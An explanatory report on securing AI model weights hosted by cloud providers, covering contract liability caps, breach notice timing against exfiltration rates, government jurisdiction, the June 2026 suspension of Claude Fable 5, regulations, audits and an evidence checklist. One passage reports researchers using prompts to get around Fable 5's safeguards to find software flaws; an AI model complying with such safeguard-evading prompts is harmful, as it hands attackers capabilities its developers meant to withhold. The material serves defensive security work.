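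The OpenAI agreement shows how such a claim might go. It caps most liability at amounts that the filing omits. Liability for breaching the security standards has its own cap, while liability for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of confidentiality has none. If thieves got in because CoreWeave had neglected a patch, the two companies could argue for years over whether a cap applied. The agreement also lists costs that count as direct damages, including notices to affected people and up to a year of credit monitoring. Those costs arise when customer records are stolen, and credit monitoring would not help a developer whose model had been stolen by a foreign government.

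Some invented figures show what a higher cap is worth. Suppose the weights are worth $10 billion to the developer, the yearly chance of theft through the provider is 1%, and the developer could prove the provider's fault in half of such thefts. Raising the cap from $500 million to $1 billion is then worth

0.01 × 0.5 × $500 million = $2.5 million a year.

If a theft would cause a $10 billion loss, cutting its annual probability from 1% to 0.9% is worth 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. It also protects outsiders whom a stolen model might harm. A high liability cap still gives the provider a reason to take care, in addition to any payout.

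Notice of an intrusion helps only if it arrives before the thief has finished copying the weights. With an outbound limit of 10 megabits per second, copying out a one-terabyte file takes 9.3 days. OpenAI promised to tell CoreWeave of incidents within 72 hours. If a provider took that long to warn a developer, about a third of the file would be gone, and a copy compressed to 144 gigabytes would have been stolen in full after 32 hours. The developer should derive the notice period from its outbound limit, and in this example should ask for 24 hours or less. The notice period normally starts when the provider becomes aware of the intrusion, so the developer also needs the logs to look for intruders that the provider has missed.

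### Which government can order whom

When a developer moves weights abroad, the host country's government can reach the machines, and the developer's own government seldom loses that power. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a US cloud provider controls, even if it is stored in another country. The table assumes a US developer and uses Germany as the example foreign location.

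| Where the weights are | Can the US government order the developer? | Can it order the host? | Can Germany reach the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's building in the US | Yes | There is no separate host | No |
| US provider's site in the US | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer's building in Germany | Yes | There is no separate host | Yes |
| US provider's site in Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
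| German provider's site in Germany | Yes | Usually only with German help, unless the provider also operates in the US | Yes |

A developer that owns the building will normally know about a government order and can challenge it, which is a clear legal advantage. A cloud provider may receive an order that forbids it to tell the customer. CoreWeave promises to give OpenAI written notice before it discloses data under legal compulsion, and reasonable help in seeking a court's protection. If an order forces CoreWeave to suspend service, it must help OpenAI contest the order. These promises can give OpenAI more time, but they can't override a valid order.

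Encryption protects stored copies of the weights better than a contract can. If only the developer holds the key, a government has to go to the developer for it. Encryption gives less protection to weights that are loaded for use, and it doesn't help if a government orders the provider to switch off the machines.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export control order to stop a developer from offering a model, without touching the machines that held it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received the order three days later. The order suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

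The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get around Fable 5's safeguards and find software flaws. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

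The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to detect and address security risks proactively. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as ending the licence requirement for exports and "deemed" exports, which occur when a company gives a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States. A developer that keeps everything in one American building can therefore still break export rules by giving a foreign employee access without a required licence.

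The effect would have been the same if Anthropic had owned every server. It still owned the weights and kept its security controls and whatever custody it had, but it lost the freedom to offer the model. Location may have affected how quickly service returned. Anthropic restored its own products on 1 July and said it would re-enable the models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services as quickly as possible.

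The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep serving some Americans. A future order could also cover people who maintain the machines. A developer would then need to know the nationality of every technician at each site, which is easier to find out for its own staff than for a cloud provider's subcontractors.

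### What the rules require

Current rules mostly make a developer write down its own security practices and follow them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about weights. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain. They must also state which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand. The code calls for a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, along with encryption and limits on physical access. The register covers rented servers as well as owned ones, but the code sets duties only for the developer, not for the company that hosts the weights.

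California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from tampering or transfer by "internal or external parties", which covers a cloud provider's staff whether or not they count as insiders. But the law has no specific rules for third-party hosting. The fine for breaking one's own framework is at most $1 million per violation, or about 35 minutes of rent under Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation. Under SB 53, a theft of weights must be reported only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report theft by a spy.

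New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both laws leave hosting arrangements to the developer.

Developers' own checks, as described in their published frameworks, are also weak. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for the role of internal audit.

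### What certificates and simulated attacks show

Providers usually offer two kinds of assurance, SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality and other matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, which makes it much more useful. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means an assessor found that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews the results.

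In both cases, the company decides which buildings and services to include, so a valid certificate may not cover the site where the weights are held. A SOC 2 report can also leave out subcontractors, such as the landlord who employs the guards. Neither certifies that the company could withstand a particular kind of attacker, and neither is designed to catch executives who approve a theft.

Auditors also work from samples, so they are more likely to find repeated violations than a single theft. Suppose a provider approves access to its servers 10,000 times a year and an auditor checks 25 of those approvals. If 1% of the 10,000 broke the rules, the auditor has a 22% chance of finding at least one. If only one approval was used for a theft, the chance of finding it is 0.25%.

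A simulated attack tests whether the controls work together. Hired testers might combine an old password, an unpatched server and an inattentive guard, each of which looks minor on an auditor's list. They also learn whether anyone noticed and how long the response took, information rarely found in a certificate. SemiAnalysis used only a customer's access and publicly known flaws to find serious faults at providers. But failed attacks are weak evidence of security, because even if testers fail ten times out of ten, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as one in four. Most tests also exclude bribery and opening live servers, the methods a developer has most reason to fear from people at the provider.

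### What an outside auditor can see at a provider

An auditor inside the building can check facts that are hard to establish remotely. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how countries could check each other's AI data centres and found that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. On a smaller scale, a developer's auditor could compare serial numbers with the developer's list and look for added devices or cables.

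The same study describes a way to check a chip's location from a distance. Several servers in known places send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. A provider can delay a reply but can't make it faster than light allows. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine can then answer from the expected place.

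Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. These may be the best defence against a provider's managers, who can alter logs and prepare for an announced visit but need technicians to carry out a theft. The developer could require the provider to let auditors interview technicians privately and to give staff a protected way to report an order to copy a customer's data.

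An auditor can't tell whether somebody copied the weights last month and then removed the device they used. A cloud provider may also keep auditors out of areas shared with other customers. Inspection is easier at a site built for one developer and easier still in the developer's own building, though the developer then has to let outsiders look for its mistakes.

### Evidence to ask for and warning signs

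A developer should collect this evidence before placing weights at a site and at least once a year afterwards. Most of it applies equally to a building the developer owns.

| Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| A list of every building and server that holds weights, checked against serial numbers | The provider will name only a region, or the count is wrong |
| A SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers those buildings | The report leaves out the site, the landlord or a maintenance firm |
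| Access logs sent continuously to the developer's own systems | Logs arrive only on request, or have gaps |
| Results of a recent simulated attack, including which steps the staff noticed | The provider forbids testing or shares only a summary |
| A drill in which the provider gave warning within the agreed time | The provider has never reported even a minor incident |
| The name and employer of everyone who can open a server | The developer first hears of a subcontractor from a repair record |
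| A destruction record for every drive that leaves a server | A removed drive is missing from the record |
| A written procedure for government orders, including who will tell the developer | The provider won't commit to challenging an order |
| A rehearsed move to another site | Moving would take longer than the notice period |
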